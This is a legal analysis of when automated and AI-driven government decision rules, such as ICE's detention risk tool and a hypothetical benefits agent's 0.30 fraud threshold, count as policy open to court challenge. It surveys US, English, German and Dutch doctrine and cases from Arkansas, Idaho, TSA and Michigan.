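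Evans and Koulish published the scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) after more than six years of information requests, appeals and litigation. The software scored danger to the public, based mainly on criminal history, and separately scored flight risk, subtracting points for ties such as a family or a lawyer. It rated each score low, medium or high, and a table combined the two ratings into one of four results: release, detention with a bond available, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor with no recommendation. At first it recommended release only for people rated low on both. Supervisors made the final decision and had to explain any disagreement with the software.

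Officers often disagreed with the tool. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* cites a government figure that officers overrode nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in its first year. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, covering 19 versions of the algorithm. Obama administration officials had meant the tool to nudge officers towards less detention, but officers objected more often to its low ratings than to its high ones. The administration responded by repeatedly editing the algorithm to reduce dissent.

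In January 2014, ICE headquarters told its field offices that new scoring would fit officers' "actual Detain/Release decisions" better and reduce overrides. Evans and Koulish show how small the adjustments could be. ICE lowered the top of the low-danger band from 4 points to 3, so two traffic offences within five years, which still scored 4, now counted as medium danger and ruled out a recommendation of release. Some other changes favoured release by giving more credit for a settled home and close family. The documents contained no evidence that people with low ratings had gone on to commit crimes after release. ICE had fitted the tool to its officers' habits, and the override rate fell to 7.6%.

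ICE made this adjustment by hand and recorded it in a memo. An AI agent that learns from caseworkers' approvals could make similar adjustments continuously, without producing a memo that anyone could request.

Later changes followed presidential policy. In February 2015 ICE aligned the scores with President Obama's new enforcement priorities. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 flight-risk points, when 9 were enough for a high rating. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone. On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release as well. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said in a statement quoted by Defense One (2018) that ICE did this to follow an executive order. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, points out that ICE made this change by reconfiguring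 software, without rulemaking.

Officers could still release people. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimated how much the new version reduced releases by comparing decisions just before and after the change, assuming that nothing else relevant changed abruptly on the same date. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. ICE had also made the tool refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, so it now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Officers had previously overridden well over half of its release recommendations, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. When they did, supervisors were more likely to overrule them after the change than before.

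Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the release option from the effect of changing the flight-risk scores at the same time. Still, the estimate is better evidence than the rise in detentions cited in NYCLU's complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, because that rise also depends on whom ICE chose to arrest. According to the complaint, the number of people without criminal records whom ICE detained tripled in 2017 to more than 43,000.

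### Proving a policy from statistics

In February 2020, Jose Velesaca, a detainee in New York, sued on behalf of people ICE's New York office had held without bond. The lawsuit alleged that since mid-2017 the office had followed an unannounced policy of detaining nearly everyone it arrested. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed ICE's records for the plaintiffs.

| People released or offered a bond | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
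|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the data | 29% of 13,532 | under 2% of about 6,900 |
| People the tool rated low on both risks | 47% of 874 | 4% of 322 |

At the earlier rate, about 151 of the 322 low-risk people in the second period would have had a chance to go home, but only 12 did.

In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), ICE's main defence was that the policy did not exist. A deputy director of the New York office swore that officers considered each person individually, and that 2,108 of the 2,477 people arrested in the 2019 fiscal year had a conviction or a pending charge. Judge Hellerstein replied that this could explain the fall in releases only if the share of such people had risen sharply around 2017. ICE didn't argue that it had, and the record showed more arrests of people with no criminal background. Hellerstein wrote that ICE could not "credibly dispute that which its own data strongly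 shows".

ICE also objected that the plaintiffs could point to no regulation, letter or memo, and that courts may review only "final agency action". The judge held that an agency's actions and their effects can show finality, even without written evidence. He cited the D.C. Circuit's decisions on the groundwater model and the table of fines. He also cited *Damus v. Nielsen* (2018), in which two ICE offices had refused every parole application over eight months and two others had refused 92% and 98%, although ICE had once granted more than 90%. Individual appeals were not an adequate substitute for court review, because they came weeks or months later and the plaintiffs were challenging the policy behind the first decision.

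The ruling was preliminary, so the plaintiffs had shown only that they would probably win. ICE had also conceded that a no-release policy would be unlawful, at least without notice and comment, which left little to argue about once the judge found that the policy probably existed. Unlike ICE, the state agency could also argue that its threshold of 0.30, if it exists, is a lawful way to choose claims for checking.

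The plaintiffs also argued that officers ignored detainees' disabilities, but they had no similar data to prove it, so the judge ordered nothing on that claim. Claimants who suspect that the address rule is in use would likewise need records of who had moved. If claimants had the scores, the 0.30 cut-off would be easier to prove than ICE's policy, because a plot of holds against scores would jump at exactly 0.30. They would not need data from an earlier period for comparison.

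The practice was harder to end than to prove. The judge forbade the New York office to apply stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. In the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the plaintiffs' lawyers say ICE kept using the 2017 version of the tool. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* records that in December 2020 they asked the court to enforce its order. The parties settled in March 2022. Three years later the lawyers returned to court, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) gives their figures of one release and no bonds between January 2024 and February 2025. Newsday reports that the same judge found that ICE had violated the settlement, and The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* adds that he ordered continued monitoring.

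Most of those 14 months fell under President Biden, so the practice seems to have outlasted the administration that began it. Hausman estimated that the 2017 change halved releases, but in New York they fell by more than nine-tenths, so the software is only part of the explanation. Caseworkers may already have adopted a bad rule by the time an operator deletes it from its AI agent.

Another court might not be able to issue the same order today, because in *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022) the Supreme Court read the immigration statute as barring most injunctions for whole classes of detainees. That limit does not apply to cases about unemployment benefits.

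### Other ways to attack a practice

Under section 11340.5 of California's Government Code, no state agency may "issue, utilize, enforce, or attempt to enforce" a general rule that counts as a regulation unless the rule has gone through the state's rulemaking procedure. Lawyers call a rule that breaks this ban an underground regulation. *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996) concerned a manual in which the state's labour-standards office had written that California's overtime rules covered crews on boats serving oil platforms off Santa Barbara. The California Supreme Court set out two conditions for a regulation. First, the agency must intend the rule to apply generally, and a rule for how it will treat a class of cases counts as general. Second, the rule must implement, interpret or make specific the law the agency administers, or govern the agency's procedure.

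The manual met both conditions, so the policy was void. California has no general exemption for interpretive rules, so its ban is wider than the federal one. The 0.30 cut-off easily meets the second condition, and an agency that runs an AI agent with a fixed threshold is plainly "utilizing" something. Intention is harder to show. *Tidewater* also excluded interpretations that arise in deciding specific cases, and a state agency could say that its AI agent's rule arose that way. A successful challenge doesn't guarantee a different result either. The court disregarded the manual, read the overtime rules itself, and concluded that they could cover the crews anyway.

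Section 1983 of title 42 of the US Code lets people sue a city or county for money when it violates their federal rights. *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) concerned a New York City policy that forced pregnant employees to take unpaid leave before they medically needed it. The Supreme Court held that a local government is liable for its policies, including a "custom" that was never formally approved, but not merely because it employs a wrongdoer. The custom must be "so permanent and well settled" that it has the force of law, a standard the Court took from an earlier case. Federal appeals courts generally also require that policymakers knew or should have known of the custom.

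*Monell* would not help the woman with the score of 0.31, because the Court held in 1989 that a state is not a "person" who can be sued under section 1983. If a county ran the programme, she would still have to show that the cut-off violated a federal right, for example by stopping a benefit without a fair hearing, because an unfair number would not be enough on its own.

English courts object to secrecy itself. From April 2006 to September 2008, the Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and were awaiting deportation, but its caseworkers followed an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. In *Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this made the two claimants' detention unlawful. Lord Dyson reasoned that people have a right to have their cases considered under whatever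 lawful policy is in force, and therefore to know what that policy is, so that they can make relevant arguments. Each claimant received £1 in damages, because the Home Office would have lawfully detained them under the published policy anyway.

On this reasoning, the state agency should have told claimants about the address rule if English law had applied to it. But Lord Dyson accepted that a public body need not publish drafts while a policy is still evolving, and that it may have compelling reasons, such as national security, to keep some policies secret. An operator could argue that its AI agent's threshold is always evolving and that publication would help fraudsters. The first argument would excuse the operator from ever publishing the threshold, even though a rule that changes every month still decides that month's claims. The second is a stronger reason to withhold the exact score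 than to withhold the kinds of fact that raise it.

A published policy can still be unlawful in England if officials refuse to consider exceptions, which lawyers call fettering a discretion. The leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), concerned a numerical threshold. The ministry had a policy of refusing government investment grants for items costing less than £25, and the British Oxygen Company had applied for grants after spending over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords ruled against the company because the ministry had listened to its case. It said an authority could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

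The rule against fettering applies well to accumulated rules because it doesn't depend on who made them or when. It requires officials to listen to arguments against applying a rule, and an official who doesn't know about the 0.30 cut-off can't do that. The agency's ignorance might be a defence under *Monell* or *Tidewater*, but here it would count against the agency. The woman would win a fresh decision by somebody with an open mind, who might hold her claim again.

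### Practice that binds its maker

The man with the score of 0.22 needs a different kind of law. American lawyers would first think of *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi was facing deportation and asked an immigration board for relief. The Attorney General's regulations required the board to use its own judgment, but Accardi alleged that before the board ruled, the Attorney General had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" to deport that included him. The Supreme Court held that the Attorney General had to follow the regulations while they were in force, and ordered a hearing on whether the list had influenced the board's decision.

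Courts have extended the *Accardi* principle to some internal procedures that protect individuals. It still depends on a rule or procedure that the agency set out, so it does little for a man relying on a threshold that nobody adopted. In *Velesaca*, the principle worked against an unwritten practice, because ICE was detaining everyone when its regulations called for individual decisions. The woman with 0.31 might use *Accardi* similarly if a state regulation entitled her to an individual assessment.

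The man's better argument is that the agency must explain a change in its practice. In *INS v. Yang* (1996), the Supreme Court said that an agency with wide discretion can limit that discretion by announcing and following a general policy, either by rule or "by settled course of adjudication". An irrational departure from that policy can then be unlawful, although an open change of policy need not be. Judge Hellerstein quoted a later decision that applied the duty to explain to practices a court infers from an agency's conduct. The state agency would have to say why a score of 0.22 now justifies a hold. "The investigators had little to do" is a poor reason, but a new wave of fraud among low-scoring claims would be a good one. The agency could then keep the threshold at 0.10 instead of restoring the old one.

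Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, English courts can sometimes hold a public body to a promise or a regular practice. When civil service unions challenged the government's ban on unions at GCHQ, its listening centre, the House of Lords accepted in 1984 that decades of consultation would normally have entitled staff to be consulted first. The claim failed on national security grounds. In *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte Unilever* (1996), the tax authority had accepted Unilever's late claims for relief on about 30 occasions over more than 20 years, then rejected some for being late. The Court of Appeal found this so unfair that it was an abuse of power, even though the authority had made no promise.

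*Unilever* is encouraging for the man, because the practice in that case looks more like an unexamined habit than a policy. But Unilever knew how the authority had treated its own claims, and it is harder to rely on how other people were treated. In *Davies v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2011), taxpayers argued that officials had a settled practice more generous than their published guidance. The Supreme Court required a practice "so unambiguous, so widespread, so well-established and so well-recognised" that it carried a commitment to people like them, and the evidence fell far short. A threshold that claimants have never heard of can't be well recognised. The man could point to his own weekly payments, but six months of them is much weaker evidence than the 20 years of practice in *Unilever*.

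German law reaches a stronger result by relying on equality. Article 3(1) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, makes all people equal before the law. German courts infer from this that an authority with discretion binds itself by its steady practice (*Selbstbindung der Verwaltung*) and needs an objective reason to treat a similar case differently. Where the authority has written guidelines, the courts look at how officials actually apply them, as long as whoever issued them approved or tolerated that practice. The man would need to show that other people with scores of 0.22 were being paid, but not that he had known about the threshold.

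The protection is limited, because an authority may change its practice for the future if it has an objective reason and applies the change to everyone. It must also depart from its practice in unusual cases. Nobody can demand equal treatment under an illegal practice, so past payments would not help him if the statute required a closer check on claims like his. German self-binding is therefore strongest against an isolated deviation. A drifting AI agent could produce many of those, for example by holding a claim at 0.27 on Tuesday and paying a similar one on Wednesday. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act generally restricts fully automated decisions to matters without discretion, though tax and social security have separate rules. In most fields, the disputed practice would therefore be that of officials using an agent.

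Dutch law gives authorities a reason to write down their practice. Under article 4:82 of the General Administrative Law Act, citing a fixed practice is enough to justify a decision only if the authority has set out that practice in a policy rule. A policy rule is a general rule that the authority formally adopts and must publish before it takes effect. Article 4:84 then requires the authority to follow the rule unless special circumstances would make the result disproportionate for someone affected.

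A Dutch benefits office could therefore keep using 0.30 without publishing it, but "we always hold claims above 0.30" would not be an adequate reason for any hold. The office would have to justify the threshold afresh to each claimant who objected, much as the D.C. Circuit requires of an agency that relies on a policy statement. Publishing the rule would save that work, but claimants could then enforce it. An office that does not know its AI agent's practice cannot cite or publish it.

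### Duration, consistency and knowledge

The doctrines differ most in what officials at the top must have known or intended.

| Doctrine | Duration and consistency | Knowledge or intention at the top | Could an AI agent's practice qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review of unwritten policy | 8 to 27 months in the ICE cases, with 92–100% of decisions one way | No written decision needed; the court infers a policy | Probably, if claimants get the data |
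| California's underground regulations | No minimum | Intention that the rule apply generally | Uncertain |
| *Monell* custom | Persistent and widespread | Policymakers knew or should have known | Yes, once complaints reach them; local bodies only |
| English secret policy | The policy actually in use | In *Lumba*, officials knew | Uncertain |
| English fettering | No minimum; one refusal to listen can be enough | None | Yes |
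| US duty to explain a change | A settled course of decisions | Unclear for a practice nobody noticed | Probably, for a stable threshold |
| English legitimate expectation | Long, clear and well recognised | Conduct amounting to a commitment, or extreme unfairness | Rarely |
| German self-binding | Steady practice in similar cases | Approval or toleration | Yes, if toleration includes failing to check |
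| Dutch policy rule | Irrelevant | Formal adoption and publication | No |

Software can easily apply a rule consistently, and an AI agent that handles thousands of claims a week can build up in a month a record that would take a field office years. Judges have usually wanted a long record to show that a practice was more than a run of similar cases. When the agent applies a fixed threshold, the number of decisions may be better evidence of this than the number of months. Time still matters when someone claims to have relied on the practice, because people need more than a week to arrange expenses such as rent around a rule.

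It is harder to show that officials knew of the policy. In *Velesaca*, ICE denied having a policy, but its parent department had publicly explained why it removed the release recommendation, so the judge was not attributing a policy to people who were unaware of it. The state agency's director, however, might truthfully swear that nobody chose 0.30. *Velesaca* suggests that this should not end the case, because the judge gave more weight to the outcomes than to the sworn denial. But a pattern of decisions is usually taken to show that officials settled on it, and that inference may be false when a rule has built up without anyone choosing it.

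A lawsuit partly solves this problem for later claimants. Once the woman's lawyer has sent the director a chart showing that holds jump at 0.30, the agency knows about the threshold, and if it leaves the threshold in place, it has at least tolerated it. That would help later claimants considerably under *Monell* and in Germany, and in California it would make it much easier to prove that the agency intended to apply the rule generally. The chart helps less for people whose claims the agent held before anyone drew it. Fettering is the more promising argument for them because it doesn't depend on what the director knew.

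## Court challenges to automated decision systems

In several lawsuits over government technology, the people affected noticed that their benefits had shrunk. Some in Arkansas lost hours of home care, and some in Idaho lost part of a yearly budget. These cases were easier to bring than a challenge to the 0.30 cut-off would be, because officials had deliberately chosen the technology and nobody had to prove that a rule existed.

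### Home care in Arkansas

Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, pays carers in Arkansas to help disabled and frail elderly people at home. For about 17 years, nurses set the hours using their own judgment, commonly up to 56 a week. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. According to Midpage (2017), a service that summarises court cases, the formula sorted people into tiers with fixed hours that nurses could not adjust.

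Seven recipients sued a year later. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, they alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43% and that people were going without food and staying in soiled clothes. Their legal claim was procedural. They argued that when the department held a rulemaking in late 2015 to merge two care programmes, its public notice never disclosed that a formula would replace the nurses' judgment.

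A judge temporarily stopped the department from reducing the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. The department argued that recipients had known about the formula and should have used its internal appeals first. The court found that the plaintiffs would probably win their claim that the notice was defective, and it excused them from the appeals because they were already suffering harm that money could not repair. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the notice had failed to describe the change or its significance. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* confirms that the ruling barred the formula for every recipient in the state until the department adopted it properly. The programme had about 8,800 recipients.

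Instead of returning the decisions to nurses, the department obtained legislators' approval within days for an emergency rule that allowed the formula without public notice, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen suspended that rule too, because recipients would have lost hours before they had a chance to comment. The federal Medicaid agency then told the state that it would not approve a method based on professional discretion, the newspaper reported, so the only method the agency would accept was the formula the court had barred.

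After taking public comments and holding five hearings, the department adopted the formula again, and Griffen lifted the ban in October 2018. By then almost 2,400 people were waiting for a decision on their applications, and more than 2,800 recipients were overdue for their yearly assessment. The department replaced the formula with a different method in January 2019, a change that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette does not attribute to the public comments. Legal Aid soon heard from about 30 people whom the department had removed from the programme under the new method.

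### Care budgets in Idaho

Idaho sets a yearly Medicaid budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. An assessor records the person's needs, and software calculates the budget from the assessment. One woman's budget for 2011 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments.

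In July 2011 the state changed the formula, and many budgets fell, by as much as 42% according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*. The state called its method a secret, and its letters gave the new amount but not the reason for the reduction (Midpage, 2015). Participants sued under Medicaid law and the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes away property, including benefits someone already receives. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the letters were inadequate, because people who don't know why their budget fell can't prepare a response.

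The plaintiffs had also obtained the history of the software. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) says the state started with 3,512 participants' records but used only 733. The others had faults such as missing assessments and identity numbers that matched nobody, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. Judge Winmill thought so many known errors suggested that there were also unknown ones and that quality control was poor.

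State officials estimated that the tool gave 10–15% of participants (360 to 540 people) too little, but they had never checked the actual number. They had planned regular tests but stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit. Before the state abolished a form of human review, reviewers had increased 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review, so this doesn't mean that 62% of all budgets were wrong.

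Because Idaho's tool had known errors, participants needed a good appeals process, but the state's was poor. One of two managers decided whether a higher budget was necessary for "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and gave no reasons for denials. At the next stage, a hearing officer could send the case back but not change the budget. Participants could look at the booklet in which the assessor had scored them but could not copy it or use it at the hearing, because a publisher owned the copyright.

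Judge Winmill applied the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much a further safeguard would reduce it, and the cost of that safeguard to the government. He ordered the state to submit plans for defining "health and safety" in writing, letting people use the booklet in appeals, and finding each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut. He also found the tool so unreliable that it took benefits away arbitrarily. He didn't strike it down, but the two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair it, so he told the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve and regularly test it. A partial settlement led to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016). The settlement allowed participants and the public to inspect and copy the state's budget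 methods.

### Airport body scanners

A lawsuit over airport body scanners, which don't decide cases, established that an agency can make a legislative rule by deploying a machine. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began using the scanners in 2007 as a second check on some passengers. In early 2010 it decided to use them everywhere in place of metal detectors, and by the end of that year it had 486 scanners at 78 airports. They produced a crude image of each passenger's unclothed body. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked TSA to hold a public rulemaking. When TSA refused, the group and two frequent flyers sued.

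TSA claimed all three exemptions from notice and comment, and the D.C. Circuit rejected them all. In *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al*, Judge Ginsburg (2011) accepted that passengers had always had to pass a checkpoint, but thought the scanner images affected their privacy too much for the change to be merely procedural. He also rejected the argument that TSA was just interpreting its regulation that passengers must comply with whatever screening is in use, because an agency could then adopt a very broad regulation and fill in strict, specific duties without consulting anyone.

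TSA also argued that the decision was a policy statement because it could stop using the scanners at any time. Ginsburg answered that the procedure in use on the day of the flight still binds the passenger. The same answer would apply to a state agency that argued it could change its 0.30 threshold next month.

The court left the scanners in place because removing them would have disrupted airport security, and told TSA to act promptly. TSA proposed a rule in March 2013, five days before the court's deadline. It still had no final rule in July 2015, when about 740 scanners were in use, according to The Rutherford Institute's *Certificate as to Parties, Rulings, and Related Cases*, a petition by groups that opposed the scanners. TSA issued the final rule in 2016, and the same court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld it in 2017 in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland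 Security*. In 2011 every passenger could choose a pat-down instead of a scan. The final rule did not guarantee that choice, so passengers had less protection than before the public was consulted.

### False fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency is the closest real counterpart to the invented claims office. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to make fraud findings without a human decision. When a claimant's record of their income didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. Anyone who didn't reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The agency then demanded repayment with interest, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

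The state later reviewed about 40,000 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 85% were wrong. Of about 22,600 findings in which staff were involved, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of human involvement, but that involvement clearly wasn't enough to prevent frequent errors.

The main lawsuits relied on due process. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the Sixth Circuit refused to dismiss due process claims against agency officials who had worked on the system. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek money from the state for violations of its constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. The agency had stopped the automatic findings years earlier. Michigan law now bars the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer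 detected an income mismatch, and requires an employee to examine the facts first.

### Attacking the rule or the decision

A rulemaking claim challenges a rule for everyone it covers, and the plaintiffs don't have to prove that the rule is bad. In *Ledgerwood*, the recipients only had to show that the public notice was defective. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, see the reliance on notice as a sign that courts and lawyers can't cope with algorithms. The recipients' lawyer received the formula as a 21-page printout that was very hard to examine, and the judge never ruled on its quality. Still, relying on notice let the recipients stop the formula throughout the state without a statistician. However, an agency can bring the same rule back after a proper procedure, as Arkansas did.

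Due process gives a person notice, reasons and a chance to respond, but it may leave the rule in place. Idaho's participants got more than that because they sued as a class and could show that the tool was unreliable. By March 2016 the case had lasted more than four years, and the court awarded their lawyers $400,234 for part of the work. An individual claimant would struggle to bring such a case. Engstrom and Ho also describe the legal scholar Danielle Citron's objection that the *Mathews* test weighs the cost of a safeguard against its value in a single case. A thorough examination of a tool may look too expensive for one claimant but be worth it for the thousands of people it affects.

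The woman with a score of 0.31 could bring a due process claim without showing that anybody adopted the cut-off. A letter that calls her claim "suspicious" without explanation is inadequate even if the agency has no rule. Judge Winmill also required written standards, and a state agency under a similar order would have to find out what its AI agent was doing before it could write them down. But she is applying for a benefit, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have a property interest. The man with a score of 0.22 clearly has one because he was already receiving a benefit.

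A first-time claimant whose payment is late also has no earlier decision to compare it with, so she can't tell from her own case that a rule has changed. People in Arkansas and Idaho could see that their care had been cut although their needs were the same.

### Explanations that software writes

Software can also affect a case by limiting the reasons an official gives. Talbert, a data scientist, argues that this happens at the Social Security Administration, which runs the federal disability programme. No court has adopted his analysis.

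Examiners who make the first decision on a disability claim must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), a program that leads them through the five steps the regulations prescribe with a series of screens and required fields. The screens determine the order in which examiners consider evidence and the options they see at each step. The program uses their answers to produce a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation. This becomes the agency's official account of the decision, and judges read it if the claimant appeals.

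Suppose the regulations allow an examiner to reason in two ways, but the screens have fields for only one. The examiner uses that one, and the document contains a complete explanation based on it. A judge who reads the document can't tell whether the examiner considered the other approach and rejected it, or never had the option. The claimant can't contest the reason for omitting that approach, because nobody had to give one. If an official had refused in writing to consider an argument, as EPA did with its groundwater model, the refusal would at least be in the file.

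Talbert's main example is an update that stopped examiners from inadvertently basing a decision on Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00, one of the agency's rules for judging whether people can work. The agency changed the software without amending the regulation. This shows that a software setting can control how examiners apply a regulation, but not that eCAT has blocked a lawful argument. If examiners had been using the rule by mistake, the update may simply have made them follow the law. Talbert gives no example of a claimant who lost because an option was missing, and he considers the case weaker than ICE's removal of its "release" recommendation, which eliminated a possible outcome. Claimants who appeal far enough also get a new hearing before an administrative law judge, who can use reasoning that the first examiner's software didn't offer, so a missing option matters most to people who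 give up after the first refusal.

The invented claims office could have the same problem. If the form for reviewing a hold has fields only for whether and when the claimant moved, every file will show that the caseworker filled them in correctly, but not that the caseworker had nowhere to record that the claimant had moved in with a sister. Comparing outcomes before and after a change to the form could reveal an effect that isn't visible in individual files.

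### Why most tools never reach a judge

Plaintiffs in the cases above had lost something specific, such as care hours or money. Engstrom and Ho studied tools used mostly earlier in the process, to choose whom to investigate or which claims to handle first. Federal courts seldom review these choices. Some officials told Engstrom and Ho that they had deliberately tested AI where judges were unlikely to examine it.

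Enforcement decisions have the strongest protection from judicial review. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to act against someone. Courts can review such a decision if a statute requires enforcement and sets a standard for it, but few statutes do. They may also be able to review it if the agency has in effect abandoned its duties, but using an algorithm merely to shorten the list of targets doesn't amount to that.

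One reason for the presumption is that judges may be unable to reconstruct why an agency did nothing. Engstrom and Ho point out that this reasoning could perversely give agencies more protection from review when they use opaque algorithms, because an explicit formula gives judges something to review and an opaque tool may not.

Under *FTC v. Standard Oil of California* (1980), people whom a tool selects for investigation can't challenge their selection in court until the proceeding ends, because starting a proceeding isn't a final decision. Suppose the Securities and Exchange Commission's software wrongly flags an investment adviser, who spends two years defending herself. If she wins, the law doesn't treat the cost of her defense as an injury that a court can remedy. If she loses, a court can call the software's error harmless because she did break the law. In both cases, the error in selecting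 her is no longer treated as separate from the question of her guilt.

The Social Security Administration uses a predictive model to find disability claims that are very likely to succeed, and fast-tracks them. People whom the model picks have no reason to sue. Someone it should have picked who later loses her claim will argue about her disability instead of the model. In *Webb v. Colvin* (2013), a federal court in Texas held that a judge's mistake about fast-track treatment didn't matter because it had not affected the final decision. People who were entitled to the benefit but received it late are harmed, because they may have borrowed money or gone without while they waited. But they eventually get back pay, so a court may think they have lost little.

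Inviting public comment doesn't always open a threshold to review. The Social Security Administration took comments on the fast-track process, but it told the public only that a model would score claims on factors such as medical history and treatment, and select those with a "high degree of probability" of success. It gave no figure for that probability, so nobody could comment on the threshold.

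Challenging a tool before it has affected anyone is also difficult. A court will usually hear such a case only if it raises a purely legal question and waiting would cause serious hardship. Whether staff can depart from a tool's recommendation is partly a question of fact, so a challenge that relies on evidence that a cut-off binds in practice may be delayed. Haim adds that judicial review is sporadic and concentrates on individual errors, while the faults of an algorithm are usually systemic. The Arkansas and Idaho cases are exceptions, but in both, the plaintiffs challenged reductions in care that had already taken effect.

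The woman with a score of 0.31, like the disability claimants whose money came late, could be left with no remedy for the delay. The state agency could call the hold a preliminary step. If a caseworker found her claim honest and paid her in full eight weeks later, the agency could argue that she had nothing left to challenge, although she had spent those weeks without money for rent.

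## Tests for when an agent's rule counts as policy

If the woman with a score of 0.31 did reach a judge, her lawyer would have to explain why a threshold that nobody chose should count as the state agency's policy. Legal scholars have proposed several tests for when government software amounts to a rule. They mostly had in mind tools that an agency had bought or built for a purpose, and their tests give conflicting answers for an AI agent that acquired its rules while operating.

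### The argument and its premises

The case for treating an accumulated rule as policy has five premises:

1. The rule is general and forward-looking.
2. It is attributable to the operator.
3. It settles a question that the statute or the operator's instructions left open.
4. It affects people outside the operator.
5. It is closed to argument in practice.

If a rule meets all five tests, the operator should treat it as its own policy. That means stating the rule, giving reasons for it, and following any public procedure the law requires for that kind of policy. Meeting the tests does not by itself mean the rule needs notice and comment, because the state agency could instead delete the rule or open it to argument.

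The 0.30 cut-off is plainly general, but its future effect is less certain, because a chart of last month's holds shows only what the agent did, and it might act differently tomorrow. An example in *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) weakens this objection. A machine-learning system sets the traffic lights in Los Angeles. A red light is the rule for everyone on that street at that moment, although no human decided it should be red and no official can really explain why it is. So a rule can be very short-lived and still govern the next driver. A note in an agent's memory has future effect in the same sense, because the agent will read it when the next claim comes in. For a tendency in the weights, the only evidence about the next claim is how the agent treated earlier claims or test claims.

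Haim doubts that learned rules usually settle anything new. Legislative rules rarely draw a bright line. They set goals and factors, and officials have always filled in the rest. On this view, an algorithm that learns a pattern and recommends an audit is also filling in the rest, though it may seem to have created a new standard. Similarly, an agent that holds the claims of recent movers is doing what clerks did when they applied the word "suspicious".

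Haim's point is sound for predictions. An agent decides nothing on the state's behalf when it learns that claims sharing a bank account with ten others are usually fraudulent, because that is a question of fact. But setting a cut-off also requires a value judgment about how much a wrongful hold matters. Clerks each made this judgment for themselves, so no single clerk settled the question for the state.

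The premise about outsiders is false for many rules. The Social Security Administration has software that groups similar disability claims for processing, which Engstrom and Ho regard as internal organisation. An AI agent could accumulate a hundred such rules, about which file to open first or how to word a summary, without affecting anyone's benefit. An operator would have to sort its agent's rules by their effect on claimants to know which ones the argument covers.

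Courts have been least consistent about whether a rule is closed to argument. EPA lost the groundwater case although its model left officials some discretion. Engstrom and Ho contrast that decision with *Association of Irritated Residents v. EPA* (2007). EPA had promised livestock operations that it would not bring enforcement actions against them while it developed a way to measure their emissions. The promise left EPA no discretion, but the D.C. Circuit declined to call it a legislative rule because otherwise nearly every consent agreement between an agency and a company would be one. The case would not help the state agency much, because the livestock operations had signed agreements and benefit claimants have agreed to nothing.

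In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Social Security Administration use a table of medical and vocational factors, known as the grid, to settle questions it would otherwise have had to argue in every disability hearing. But the agency had put the grid through notice and comment, and claimants could still present evidence and argue that the grid did not fit their situation. Haim finds it unclear whether an algorithm that an agency adopted only as guidance would pass the same test. An accumulated rule has not gone through a public procedure either, and a claimant who does not know about the rule cannot argue that it does not fit her situation.

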